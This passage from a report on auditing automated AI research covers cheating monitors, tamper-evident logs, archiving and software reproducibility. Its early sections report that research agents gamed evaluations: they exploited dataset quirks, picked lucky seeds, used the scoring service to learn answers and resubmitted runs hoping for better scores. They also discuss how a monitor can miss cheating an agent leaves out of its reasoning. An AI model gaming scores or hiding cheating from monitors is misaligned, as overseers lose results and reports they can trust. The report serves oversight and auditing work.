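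The record should also cover how the scan was done. A program cut each trajectory into chunks, and a model gave each chunk a suspicion score from 1 to 5. A single score of 4 or more marked the whole trajectory as suspicious. Anthropic's summary of the study mentions only Opus 4.8 as the monitor, but the appendix to the full paper shows that Sonnet 5, a weaker model, scored the chunks and Opus 4.8 reviewed the trajectories that Sonnet 5 had marked. Estimating how much the scan missed requires knowing this, because Opus 4.8 could not catch anything in the trajectories that Sonnet 5 left unmarked.

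Two charts in the paper give different totals for the number of methods. The counts of methods that the agents proposed for each fault add up to 1,660, but the breakdown by type covers 1,601. Most of the difference comes from power seeking, which has 162 methods in one chart and 125 in the other. Repeated submissions might explain this, but a checker would need the leaderboard and the descriptions to find out.

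Chen and colleagues link to a public repository for their code and benchmarks, and Anthropic says it has released the software that ran the agents. Neither mentions releasing the trajectories, the full set of frozen descriptions or the trained models, though the paper's appendix prints a few of the descriptions. An outsider could use the released materials to try to rerun a method or start a new search, but could not repeat the scan for cheating with a better monitor.

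### Logs outside the agents' sandbox

Anthropic had announced an earlier study of this kind on 14 April 2026, the one whose nine agents worked for 800 hours. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked the agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one had half a billion. Results were scored on a scale from the weak model's accuracy (0 percent) to the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels (100 percent). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 23 percent. The agents reached 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

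The result did not transfer well. One of the agents' two most representative ideas worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while the other failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a high-scoring idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not solve the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the datasets, picked lucky random seeds, and used the scoring service to learn some of the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted this. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so their best scores are biased upward, as the August scores were. The scoring service is the natural place to count submissions because the agents did not run it.

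Wen and colleagues ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and kept the important logs outside it so that the agent could not delete them by accident. They consider the logs valuable because an agent's failed ideas and bad settings are all "recorded by default", while human researchers usually publish only what worked. They say they released the sandbox, the datasets and the baseline methods, but they do not list the logs among the released materials.

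Wen and colleagues imposed no fixed workflow because their agents did worse with one in preliminary trials. Good records still seem to need some fixed steps, since nobody can freeze a description before the results are in unless the agent has to stop and write it. The August agents did well under such a rule, so it may hurt performance only modestly, but the two studies set different tasks and neither measured this effect.

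### What hashes and timestamps prove

A reader in 2031 may ask how anyone knows that Chen and colleagues' descriptions date from before the results. Their system froze the text, but the same organisation ran the system, the agents and the evaluator. A hash with a timestamp from an outside service gives stronger evidence. It works as follows:

1. The agent's system computes a hash of the description. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of `hello` begins 2cf24dba and the hash of `Hello` begins 185f8db3, so even a change of one capital letter is obvious.
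2. The system sends the hash to a timestamping service that someone else runs. The service never sees the description.
3. The service attaches the time to the hash and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
4. Years later, a checker computes the hash of the stored description, compares it with the signed one, and verifies the signature.

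If everything matches, the description existed in exactly this form by the time on the stamp, and possibly earlier. Because the service's certificate expires and signing methods weaken with age, an archive meant to last decades has to obtain a new timestamp while the old one is still trustworthy.

Logs grow line by line, so their keepers link the lines together. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row has a number *n* and a hash computed from the previous row's hash, the row number and the row's content:

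hash(*n*) = SHA-256(hash(*n* − 1), *n*, content(*n*)).

If someone alters row 50, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash means recomputing the hash of every later row too. Someone who controls the whole log can do this undetected, unless an outsider holds an earlier copy of the latest hash. Timestamping that one hash makes later changes to any of the rows before it detectable.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which applies these methods to agent runs, traces linked timestamps to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta. It also uses a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines hashes in pairs until one remains. With a timestamp on that last hash, the owner of one of 1,601 descriptions can prove it belonged to the set by showing about eleven other hashes, without revealing the other descriptions.

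None of this shows that a record was true when the agent made it. If an agent writes that it used no benchmark data and the system timestamps the statement, a checker learns when the agent made the claim but not whether it is true. Timestamps can also make a weak prediction look good. An agent could timestamp ten contradictory predictions and later show only the one that came true. A checker could detect this only with a full list of the agent's timestamps.

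A hash also cannot show that something is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents' logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but cannot guarantee that all of them do. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that when an organisation keeps a protected log of its own agents, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

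The remedy is to have a separate process keep a second record. The process described in *Hearsay* (2026) logs every request an agent's software sends to the model and every reply. A program then compares this log with the software's own record. Entries that appear only in the log were omitted from the record, and entries that appear only in the record were invented or rewritten. A program has to make the comparison, because readers given the log but not the comparison did no better. Most of what they cited from the log was the agent's own words, which prove only that the agent said them.

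Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that before such a comparison begins, it needs an exact rule, the actions and period the rule covers, records from named writers, and a way to decide. For the August study, the claim might be that every model the agents trained between two dates had a frozen description before it had a score. The relevant records would be the timestamped descriptions, the evaluator's log and the GPU provider's list of jobs. The agents would write only the descriptions. One score that came before its description would contradict the claim. To support the claim, a checker would have to match every training job to a description, and a gap in the job list would make the claim undecidable in Zhao's terms.

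Trajectories may contain passwords or personal data that nobody should keep for decades. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the hash of each row covers a fingerprint of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, so the keeper can erase the text and log the erasure without breaking the hash chain. A later checker will know that text was erased but cannot read it, so the keeper should erase as little as possible.

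### The agent's reasoning as evidence

The written reasoning in a trajectory can show why an agent took a step, which the code and scores don't record. In the August study, one agent wrote that resubmitting was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which showed that it was hoping for a better number. A reviewer with only the code would have seen a replication, which is ordinary good practice because it shows how much the score varies.

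An admission like this is strong evidence of cheating. The lack of one is weaker evidence of honesty, and how much weaker depends on how often cheating agents reveal it in their reasoning. Suppose that 5 percent of trajectories involve cheating, and that the monitor raises no false alarms and catches 90 percent of the cheats. The chance that a passing trajectory hides a cheat is then 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5 percent. If a later model reveals only 20 percent of its cheating, the chance is about 4 percent, so close to the original 5 percent that the overseer has learned almost nothing from the scan. These rates are invented, and Chen and colleagues do not know the real ones. They note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select its runs.

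It therefore seems best to treat the agent's reasoning as a set of claims to check against records the agent did not write. If an agent explains that it dropped a dataset because the files were corrupt, a checker can look for the error message in the tool results and open the files. If the agent gives no reason, the checker can still use the reasoning text to find where to look. Keeping the text also lets people measure the monitor later by counting how many of the cheats found by other means had left a sign in the reasoning.

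### Formats for the whole package

A complete, timestamped set of files is of little use if nobody can tell which log supports which claim. RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) is a format for labelling such a set. A machine-readable metadata file at the top of the folder lists the contents and describes who made them and how they relate to each other. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) objects that RO-Crate makes archival bundles that an agent cannot execute, and that it does not capture the decisions behind a result. A crate can hold a trajectory or a container image, but the format requires neither.

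Liu and colleagues propose a more demanding format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, which is a package of four folders. The first contains the claims, along with the result that would refute each one and the experiments that test it. The second holds code and settings, the third a branching history of the research, including dead ends, and the fourth the raw outputs. Each claim links to its experiments, which link to the outputs. At the end of each working session, an AI assistant updates the package with what happened and marks whether a person or an AI suggested each step.

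The history folder keeps a record of failed runs, which a normal paper would not report. Liu and colleagues examined 24,008 agent runs on research engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90 percent of the cost. It is less clear that the format helps people or agents reproduce results. In a test on 15 papers, agents with the new packages met 64.4 percent of the requirements, weighted by difficulty, while agents with the paper and its code met 57.4 percent. But Liu and colleagues had built the packages partly from experts' lists of what each reproduction requires, which the other agents did not have, so some of the gain must come from the extra information rather than the format.

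The explicit links make some errors easy to find. Liu and colleagues planted faults in 23 packages, and an AI auditor caught every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment but only 5 of 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. An ordinary program that follows each link would catch all of these broken links, and Liu and colleagues recommend using one.

The format leaves out much of what a rerun needs. A text file lists the software versions, hardware and random seeds, but the package need not contain the software itself. For a new algorithm, the code folder may hold only the core modules, and a future agent is supposed to write the rest. The rerun would then be partly a reimplementation, and if its numbers differed, it would be unclear whether the original result or the new code was wrong. The history is also only a summary, with conversational prose removed by the assistant, so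 it cannot replace the raw trajectory when checking for cheating.

Liu and colleagues argue that packages made today will stay valid because more capable agents will get more out of them. That is plausible for reimplementation, but a better agent cannot recover lost data or lost model replies. They acknowledge that their packages decay as dependencies change, and suggest that agents could repair a package whenever they use it. They leave this repair and the long-term availability of the checking software to future work.

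## Storing code and data where they can still be found

The keeper of a completed package has to deposit it somewhere and give later checkers a link. The link may stop working (link rot), or it may open something other than what the paper cited (content drift). Link rot produces an error message, but Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Scholarly Context Adrift* that readers have no way to notice content drift, which makes it like a silent failure in code.

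### Links in scientific papers

*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) measured link rot in 3.5 million articles on science, technology and medicine from 1997 to 2012. The articles came from arXiv, the publisher Elsevier and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The study covered about a million links to resources such as project websites, software and blogs, but excluded links to other journal articles, which have DOIs to protect them. A program requested every linked page and retried the failures two weeks later.

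*Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2015) gives link rot rates of 13 percent on arXiv, 22 percent at Elsevier and 14 percent in PubMed Central for articles from 2012. For articles from 2005, the rates were 18, 41 and 36 percent. It describes these figures as shares of articles, but the charts in the paper it summarises plot shares of links.

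The best-known figure from this study is that one in five articles suffers from "reference rot", meaning that at least one of its links is dead or has no archived snapshot from within 14 days of publication. About 75 percent of the links had no such snapshot, but many of those pages may not have changed. The figure therefore counts articles with web sources that a reader cannot fully confirm, which is more than the number whose sources have disappeared.

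Jones and colleagues measured content drift using the same million links. They searched 19 web archives for two snapshots of each linked page, one from before the article was published and one from after. If the text of the two snapshots matched perfectly on four measures of similarity, they assumed that the article's author had seen that text. This gave them a trustworthy original for about 30 percent of the links. In August 2015 they compared 241,091 of these originals with the live pages and found that 76 percent of the pages had changed.

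Their test counts even a small edit as a change. Under a looser test that accepts a similarity score above 80 out of 100, about 60 to 70 percent of the links from 2012 still led to much the same text, as did 40 to 60 percent of those from 2009. But they could only test pages that stayed the same around the date of publication, so they probably missed the pages that change fastest. The home page of the IceCube neutrino observatory, which a paper cited in August 2009, looked completely different that month than it had in May, while a page on the website of an astronomy institute in Hawaii hadn't changed in 19 years.

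Web pages in general may decay faster than the ones scientists cite. Jones and colleagues mention that Jackson checked pages from the UK Web Archive and found that about 60 percent had vanished or become unrecognisable after two years.

Klein and Van de Sompel recommend saving a snapshot in a web archive when citing a page, and giving the page's original address and the date along with the snapshot's address. If that archive closes, a reader can use the original address and date to look for a copy in another archive. Few human authors do this, but the software that runs an agent could do it for every page the agent opens.

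### Links to code

Many papers now link to code, usually in a repository (a collection of code and its history of changes) on GitHub, a commercial hosting site. Escamilla, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Cited But Not Archived*, extracted 253,590 links to GitHub and three similar hosts from 2.6 million papers on arXiv and PubMed Central. About 94 percent of the links still worked, including 95 percent of those to GitHub and 76 percent of those to Bitbucket. Links to Gitorious and Google Code, two older hosts, no longer lead to the cited code because both services have closed.

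*How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) likewise reports that nearly all the repositories linked to software engineering papers were still available in 2021. But few of the researchers had also deposited their code in a permanent archive.

If a repository disappears from its host, a checker can look for it in web archives, which save pages of all sorts, or in Software Heritage, a non-profit that copies public source code and its development history. Escamilla and colleagues found at least one web archive snapshot for 81 percent of the links and found 68 percent of the repositories in Software Heritage.

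The higher figure for web archives is misleading, because a snapshot of a repository's home page usually doesn't include the code. *GitHub Repository Complexity Leads to Diminished Web Archive Availability* (Calano, Weigle and Nelson, 2025) checked how much of the code behind more than 12,000 repository home pages, mostly from GitHub, the Internet Archive had saved. On average, the archive had less than 5 percent of a repository's source files, and for most repositories it had none. It had only about 15 percent even of the files that the home page linked to directly.

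Of the 2,823 repositories with dead links, Escamilla and colleagues class 32 percent as unrecoverable because they found no copy in Software Heritage or in web archives. Another 31 percent survived only in web archives, and most of their code is probably lost too. The remaining 37 percent or so have a copy in Software Heritage.

The copy may also be of the wrong version. When Software Heritage had no copy of a repository at the time of publication, it typically took about a year to make one, and the owner could change or delete the code in the meantime. For another 7,440 repositories, its latest copy predated the paper by an average of 253 days. Someone who reruns such a copy may be testing code from before the final experiments.

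*Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) explains that anyone can ask Software Heritage to archive a public repository, even anonymously, so researchers don't have to wait for it to find their code. An outsider could request this today for the repository that Chen and colleagues released with their study of the ten faults.

### Archives that close

Universities and research institutes also run archives for papers and data. Librarians call these repositories too, but they are very different from GitHub repositories. Macgregor and Davidson tested 3,751 of these archives in June 2025 for *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2025) and found that 824 (22 percent) were dead. In 751 cases the domain name no longer existed, so every link to the archive had failed at once.

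Some of the dead archives are what Macgregor and Davidson call zombies, meaning that the institution has reopened the archive at a new address, often with different software, without redirecting the old links. The files may well be safe, but a checker who has only the link in the paper will not reach them.

Macgregor and Davidson estimate that about 1 percent of the archives close each year. This estimate is probably too low, because their formula treats all 3,751 archives as if they had been open for the whole 23-year period. One of their sources, a 2006 registry, listed only 301 archives in Europe.

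Macgregor and Davidson also found 12,040 publications that cite material in dead archives. They could compare the publication date with the archive's closing date in 10,375 cases, and in 2,801 of these (27 percent) the archive had closed before publication. They give 37 percent, apparently because they divided by the number of cases in which the archive was still open. They suspect that authors work from saved PDFs and never try the link again. An agent that copies references from its literature notes could easily do the same, so its software should test every link before the paper goes out.

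### Which hosts lose the fewest links

*A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) compared kinds of host within one field. The researchers found 4,071 links to artifacts in 3,650 articles from 64 conferences on software engineering and programming languages, held between 2011 and 2020. They used a program to request each link, and hand checks of a sample showed that it misjudged a few percent of them. The table gives the results for the main kinds of host.

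| Where the link led | Links | Broken | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI or similar identifier | 256 | 3 | 1% |
| Publisher's site | 832 | 12 | 1% |
| Public code host, such as GitHub | 1,527 | 63 | 4% |
| Personal website | 66 | 8 | 12% |
| Project website | 248 | 35 | 14% |
| Institutional website | 733 | 170 | 23% |
| File-sharing service | 25 | 9 | 36% |

Some of the articles had an "Available" badge, which requires a host with a long-term storage policy. Winter and colleagues compared articles with and without the badge, counting only those for which they had found at least one link. They found no working link for 0.4 percent of the articles with the badge and 9.7 percent of those without it. The 0.4 percent was three articles, and when they checked these by hand, two did have working links.

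A more common problem was a missing link to the artifact. For eight of the 754 articles with the badge, neither the text nor the publisher's records contained one. Winter and colleagues found those artifacts only by searching the web or looking through the conference's submission records.

The age of the links explains some of the difference between hosts. The badge dates from 2017, and from that year authors increasingly used DOIs and publishers' sites instead of institutional websites. Links to the safer hosts are therefore newer on average and have had less time to break. Winter and colleagues acknowledge this but don't correct their percentages for it.

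The 8,503 links in Federer (2022), *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE*, all come from articles published between 2014 and 2016, so differences in age largely don't affect comparisons between types of link. According to Briney (2024), *Measuring data rot*, 98 percent of the DOIs Federer tested by hand led to the data, compared with 78 percent of ordinary web addresses. The type of link therefore seems to matter even when age is similar, although authors who use DOIs may also be more careful in other ways.

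Briney's own study tested 2,166 links to data from researchers at Caltech in May 2023 and found that 1.7 percent of the DOIs and 5.9 percent of the ordinary web addresses had failed. Most of the links were less than four years old. On GitHub, 5 of 152 links were dead, which is close to the result of Winter and colleagues. But 7 of the 14 links to Elsevier's ScienceDirect site no longer worked, a much higher rate than the 1 percent for publishers in the table. Briney notes that journals often break links when they move to a new platform. The table's 1 percent comes from conferences in a single publisher's digital library, so it may not hold for other publishers.

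None of these tests of code and data links checked for content drift in general, so a link that opened the wrong version of a dataset would usually have counted as working.

### A package with twenty links

Small rates of loss add up when a package depends on many links. Suppose an agent deposits its own code but only links to the 20 datasets, benchmarks, models and libraries that the code uses. If each link fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

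probability that all 20 survive = (1 − *q*)²⁰.

If a package depends on 20 links that fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.82 at the 1 percent loss rate that Winter and colleagues found for DOIs. The chance falls to 0.44 at the 4 percent rate for public code hosts, so the package is more likely than not to be incomplete, and to about 0.005 at the 23 percent rate for institutional websites. These rates describe links of mixed ages at one moment, so they don't predict how many links will be dead in any particular year.

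Links to the same host often fail together, so losses are not independent. In the extreme case, 20 links to one host either all work or all fail, again with a 4 percent chance of failure. The probability that they all survive is then 0.96, compared with 0.44 if they were independent, but the chance of losing them all rises from practically zero to 4 percent. Real packages fall between these two cases, since owners delete single repositories and companies close whole hosts.

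The agent can avoid most of this risk by copying the files into the package wherever their licences allow. A checker then needs one working link instead of 20. For anything that has to stay outside the package, a second copy on another host greatly reduces the risk. If each of two hosts independently loses an item with probability 0.04, both lose it with probability 0.0016, and the chance that all 20 items survive somewhere rises from 0.44 to 0.97. Two copies on the same host give much less protection, because both disappear if it closes.

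### How DOIs and Software Heritage identifiers work

In a DOI such as `10.5281/zenodo.3951724`, the number before the slash belongs to the organisation that registered the DOI, here Zenodo, a general-purpose research archive. The text after the slash identifies the item. When a reader follows the DOI, a server looks up the item's current web address in the DOI system's records and redirects the browser to it.

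A DOI fails like any other link if nobody updates its record when the item moves. Briney found 13 DOIs that no longer worked, and two organisations had registered six of them. Jones and colleagues explain that publishers have a strong incentive to maintain their DOIs because they want people to use their collections. The owner of a project website usually has no such reason to keep the links in other people's papers working.

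A Software Heritage identifier, which is now an international standard, doesn't need this upkeep because anyone can compute it from the content. For a single file, a program adds a short header with the file's length and computes a hash of the result. A file that contains only the word `hello` has the identifier

`swh:1:cnt:b6fc4c620b67d95f953a5c1c1230aaab5db5a1b0`

where `1` is the version of the scheme and `cnt` is short for "content". The identifier of a folder is a hash of the names and identifiers of everything in it. The identifier of a saved version of the code is a hash of the main folder's identifier along with the author, the date and the identifier of the previous version. A change to any file therefore also changes the identifiers of its folder and of the whole version. A paper can also add line numbers to a file's identifier and so cite the exact lines that compute a result.

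A checker can confirm that code is authentic, wherever it comes from, by recomputing its Software Heritage identifier from the code itself and comparing the result with the identifier in the paper. This would work even if Software Heritage closed and a copy of the code turned up on an old laptop. But the identifier would not help anyone find that copy, so a paper should also give a DOI for the whole package.

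These identifiers use SHA-1, an older hash function for which attackers can construct two different files with the same hash. Accidental changes will still show up, but if an agent might deliberately swap files, the package should also list SHA-256 hashes.

Archived code can also be hard to find because different tools compute hashes in different ways. Guix, a system for installing software, records a hash of the source code of every program it offers. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) reports that Software Heritage had 85.5 percent of this source code in a sample from 2019 to January 2024, but that Guix's hashes generally could not be used to find it there. For example, the hash of a compressed download differs from the hashes of the files inside it. An agent can avoid this problem by recording the Software Heritage identifiers during the run, while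 it still has the files.

### Choosing a place of deposit

A laboratory's own server is the easiest place to keep large or confidential files, such as trajectories containing private data. It is a poor choice for the only copy, because institutional websites had one of the worst records in Winter and colleagues' study, and outsiders would have to trust the laboratory not to alter the files.

A code host such as GitHub is good for work in progress, and its links last fairly well. But the owner can edit, rename or delete a repository at any time, or make it private. Winter and colleagues found that developers often kept changing their repositories after publication, especially those whose artifacts had passed a conference's evaluation. These changes help people who want to use the software, but a link to the repository's front page will open newer code than the paper describes. A paper should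 therefore link to the exact version that produced its results.

Software Heritage preserves exact versions of public source code and often collects them without any effort from the author. It takes only source code, so the datasets, trained models, saved outputs and trajectories need to be stored elsewhere.

A data repository such as Zenodo accepts all these kinds of file, within size limits, and gives the deposit a DOI. Its main weakness is that someone has to upload the files. Escamilla and colleagues cite a survey by Milliken and others in which only 47 percent of academics who created software had deposited it in an archive themselves. Authors also get little reward for the effort. Winter and colleagues found that articles with artifacts had significantly more citations at only two of the 64 conferences, and there only among short papers. Automated research could do better, because the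 software that runs the agents can require the deposit before a result counts as finished.

Most packages are probably best stored in several of these places. The agent works on a code host, and at the end of the run its software sends Software Heritage a request to archive the final version. The software then deposits the whole package, including a copy of the code and a list of identifiers and hashes, in a data repository. Confidential files can stay on the laboratory's server, with a second copy at an outside organisation that restricts access.

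The package should also contain a licence, since other people may need permission to copy it to a new host. In a sample of 200 artifacts, Winter and colleagues found a licence file in only 96. Another 22 had a licence only on the host's web page. Winter and colleagues recommend putting the licence in the package itself, because someone who copied only the files would otherwise leave it behind.

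## Preserving the software environment

Archived code can't be run without a suitable software environment. Researchers who preserve the environment with Docker deposit either the container image (the snapshot) or the Dockerfile (the recipe), and some treat the two as equivalent. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reviewed what scientists and software engineers have written about Docker. A guide for psychologists claimed that sharing either one guarantees a replicable environment, while other publications warned that rebuilding from an old Dockerfile is unlikely to recreate the original image exactly. Malka and colleagues took their own measurements because few of the claims in Docker's favour were based on any.

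### How time enters a Dockerfile

Someone who wanted to preserve the random forest script from 2018 might have written this Dockerfile:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.7
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y libgomp1
RUN pip install numpy scikit-learn
WORKDIR /work
COPY forest.py features.csv labels.csv ./
CMD ["python", "forest.py"]
```

Docker follows the instructions in order. It downloads a base image that contains Debian Linux and Python 3.7, fetches Debian's current list of software, and installs a system library from it. Then pip, Python's installer, downloads NumPy and scikit-learn. Finally, Docker copies in the script and data and records which command to run. Each step that changes the files adds a layer, which Docker identifies by a hash, and the finished image is a stack of these layers.

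The date of the build affects the image in four places:

- The label `python:3.7` belongs to its publisher, who can attach it to a newer base image at any time. A Dockerfile can prevent this by giving the base image's hash as well.
- Debian's servers offer whatever versions are current that day.
- pip picks the newest version of each library that works with the installed Python. Writing `scikit-learn==0.20.0` would pin that library (fix its version), but the libraries that scikit-learn itself needs could still change.
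- Files carry the time of their creation, and installers write dated logs. These change the image's hash even if all the software is the same.

In October 2018 this recipe installed scikit-learn 0.20, and the script trained ten trees. Today it installs version 1.0.2, the last to support Python 3.7, and the script trains a hundred. NumPy stops at version 1.21 for the same reason, and that version still accepts `np.float` with a warning, so the script runs to the end. If the first line had specified the latest Python instead, NumPy would have raised an error at `np.float`, and an auditor would have noticed the change that pinning only part of the environment now hides.

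### Four grades of success

A rebuilt image can match the original more or less closely. Here a software package means a unit that a tool such as pip installs, for example scikit-learn, not a deposited research package. Four grades of success matter most:

- Same bits: every file is identical to the original, and so is the image's hash.
- Same versions: the image contains the same software packages in the same versions.
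- Same packages: the same software packages are there, but some versions may differ.
- Builds at all: Docker reaches the end of the recipe and produces an image of some kind.

An auditor needs the same package versions to reproduce the original forest. If an image has the same packages but not the same versions, it will contain scikit-learn, but the script might train the wrong number of trees. An image that builds successfully might still lack a library the script needs.

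Repeating a calculation rarely requires a bit-for-bit identical image, but identical bits can show whether an image came from its recipe. If an agent altered a scoring function in the installed copy of scikit-learn, a list of package versions would still show 0.20.0. If an independent rebuild gives the same hash, the auditor knows that the image contains only what the recipe and its inputs produce.

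### What became of 5,298 Docker builds

Malka and colleagues selected 5,298 builds from the logs of GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts automatically. All of the builds had succeeded between July and October 2023 and had settings the researchers could repeat. Less than two years later, they reran each one in a fresh virtual machine, and 3,836 (72 percent) still produced an image. Missing base images explained only 43 of the 1,462 failures.

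Many of the original images had disappeared by then. Malka and colleagues could retrieve only 1,541 of the 3,620 whose addresses were in the logs. They had successful rebuilds of 1,116 of these, and a scanning tool could list the software in both images for 1,096 of the pairs. The table shows how many pairs matched. In a version number such as 1.24.3, the major version is 1 and the minor version is 24.

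| What matched | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |
| Same packages and major versions | 406 | 37% |
| Same packages, major and minor versions | 271 | 25% |
| Same packages in exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |
| Same contents in every file | 4 | 0.4% |
| Same image hash | 0 | 0% |

The hashes differed in every pair because none of the projects had used `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a setting that replaces the time of the build with a fixed date.

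Most of the version changes were small. The median share of software packages that differed in version between paired environments was 22.6 percent, but it fell below 3 percent when Malka and colleagues compared only major and minor versions. A minor version change can still matter a great deal. For example, scikit-learn raised its default random forest size to a hundred trees between versions 0.21 and 0.22.

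The shares in the table exclude images that no longer build. Of the 1,541 original images that survived, only 70 (4.5 percent) had a rebuild with exactly the same software versions, so keeping only the Dockerfile would rarely have been enough to recover the original software.

Following the usual advice on writing Dockerfiles seems to help only a little. Malka and colleagues checked each Dockerfile against rules from the literature, such as pinning versions, deleting temporary files and using official base images. Compliance with the rules accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in whether an image still builds, 12 percent in exact versions, and 27 percent in file contents. Following some pinning rules was associated with slightly worse results. One possible reason is that a build fails if the Dockerfile pins a version that the server no longer offers, but Malka and colleagues warn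 against reading much into such small effects.

These figures don't show that thorough pinning is useless, because a label like `python:3.7` satisfies the rule that a base image should have a version but leaves most of the forest's environment free to change. Malka and colleagues still recommend pinning wherever possible, though they don't expect it to guarantee anything. They also found that recipes written by specialists last somewhat longer. Of 121 Dockerfiles for Docker's own official images, again from October 2023, 106 (88 percent) still built.

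### Why other studies give different figures

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) reports a much lower success rate. Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories whose owners changed a Dockerfile in 2024, and could build an image from only 1,123 (56 percent). But every build in Malka and colleagues' sample had succeeded in 2023, while some of Solarin's Dockerfiles may never have worked without settings that only their owners knew. Solarin's failures also include timeouts and repositories that would not download. The 44 percent is therefore the rate at which outsiders fail to build a Dockerfile from GitHub for any reason, including decay.

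Solarin then built each of the 1,123 images twice on the same system and compared the hashes. Only 30 pairs (2.7 percent) were identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical. The other 884 (79 percent) still differed, although hardly any time had passed between the builds. The remaining differences included system logs, caches, compiled files and random data. Even the official image for the programming language Go did not match when Solarin rebuilt it from its published recipe. Two of its five layers differed, one of them by two bytes in size.

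Many of these differences do not affect a calculation, because a program rarely reads the installer's log. Solarin recommends deleting logs and caches during the build so that the hashes are more likely to match. But a build can delete too much. Malka and colleagues mention projects that had removed the installers' own records to save space, so the scanning tool could not list what the images contained.

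Both studies used software projects of all sorts. In *Longitudinal Study of Software Environments Produced by Dockerfiles from Research Artifacts*, Guilloteau, Waehren and Ciorba (2025) looked at research code, but only at five artifacts from a computing conference. They rebuilt the Dockerfiles at the start of each month from October 2024 to July 2025. By the end, between 12 and 28 percent of the software in an environment had changed, which is similar to what Malka and colleagues found after a longer period.

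Of the 29 packages installed with pip, 16 (55 percent) changed, compared with about 20 percent of those from the operating system's servers. The pip changes all happened within three months, and the other 13 packages stayed the same, perhaps because someone had pinned them. Four programs that researchers had installed by hand did not change. Guilloteau and colleagues point out that the first changes arrived within a month, about as long as a conference takes to evaluate artifacts. A reviewer who rebuilds the image may therefore already be testing a slightly different environment from the one used for the paper.

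### Identifying software by everything that went into it

Nix and Guix are tools for installing software that leave much less to the day of the build. *Lila* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring such builds, explains that they treat each software package as a function of its declared inputs. For the text editor nano, Nix works as follows:

1. The recipe for nano gives the address of the source code and its hash. Nix rejects any download with a different hash.
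2. The recipe names the other software that nano needs, such as ncurses, a library for drawing text on the screen. Each of these has a recipe of its own, and so on down to the compiler.
3. Nix computes a hash from all of this, along with the build script and the settings, and puts it in the name of the folder where nano will go, such as `/nix/store/385vk5j4...-nano-7.2`.
4. Nix builds nano in a sandbox that contains only the declared inputs, so the build cannot pick up whatever else happens to be on the machine.

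In simplified form,

id(nano) = hash(source, build script, settings, id(ncurses), id(compiler), ...).

If someone updates ncurses, id(ncurses) changes and so does id(nano), even though nano's own code hasn't changed. The old and new versions go in different folders, so they can coexist. A Software Heritage identifier also builds on the identifiers of its parts, but it describes files that already exist. Nix computes its hash before the build, so the hash identifies the build's inputs and doesn't guarantee that two builds will produce the same bits.

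A researcher can easily cite a software environment by recording which revision of the Nix or Guix package collection supplied it, because that revision fixes the recipe for every package and all its dependencies. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* describes `guix time-machine`, a Guix command that recreates the software as defined in a given revision.

### How well old Nix recipes work

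*Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2024) recomputed the identifiers of about 7 million software packages from 200 revisions of the Nix collection, and 99.99 percent matched the historical ones. The study then rebuilt 14,452 of the 14,461 packages in the oldest revision, from 2017.

*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 revisions between 2017 and 2023 and compared them bit for bit with the originals. More than 99 percent built, and in every revision but one, between 69 and 91 percent were identical to the originals. The exception was June 2020, when a change in how pip compiles Python files had reduced the share of identical Python packages to 6 percent. About 15 percent of the mismatches analysed contained the build date.

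*A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (2026) extends this work to 1,321,753 builds from 2015 to 2024. The share of identical builds rose from 35 to 93 percent over that period. All of these packages used Nix, so Nix alone cannot explain the high recent figures. Malka and colleagues give much of the credit to better compilers and years of repairs by volunteers. Changes to the preservation tool itself can also break old builds. In one revision from 2015, only 67 percent of the packages still built, because its copy of the build tool `make` crashed inside the sandbox of a newer Nix. In every other revision, more than 99 percent still built.

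Nix's 99 percent and Docker's 72 percent are not directly comparable because the builds got their files from different places. The Docker builds had to fetch theirs from the public servers of the day, while the Nix builds got source code and prebuilt dependencies from the project's own cache, which had kept everything since 2015 or earlier. Malka and colleagues calculated what would happen without the prebuilt dependencies, when a package that failed to build would block every package that depended on it. In 11 of the 29 revisions, more than 90 percent of the packages could still be rebuilt along with all their dependencies. In the other 18, an average of 36 percent failed because of a dependency. In one revision, a single testing tool, DejaGnu, blocked 51,405 other packages.

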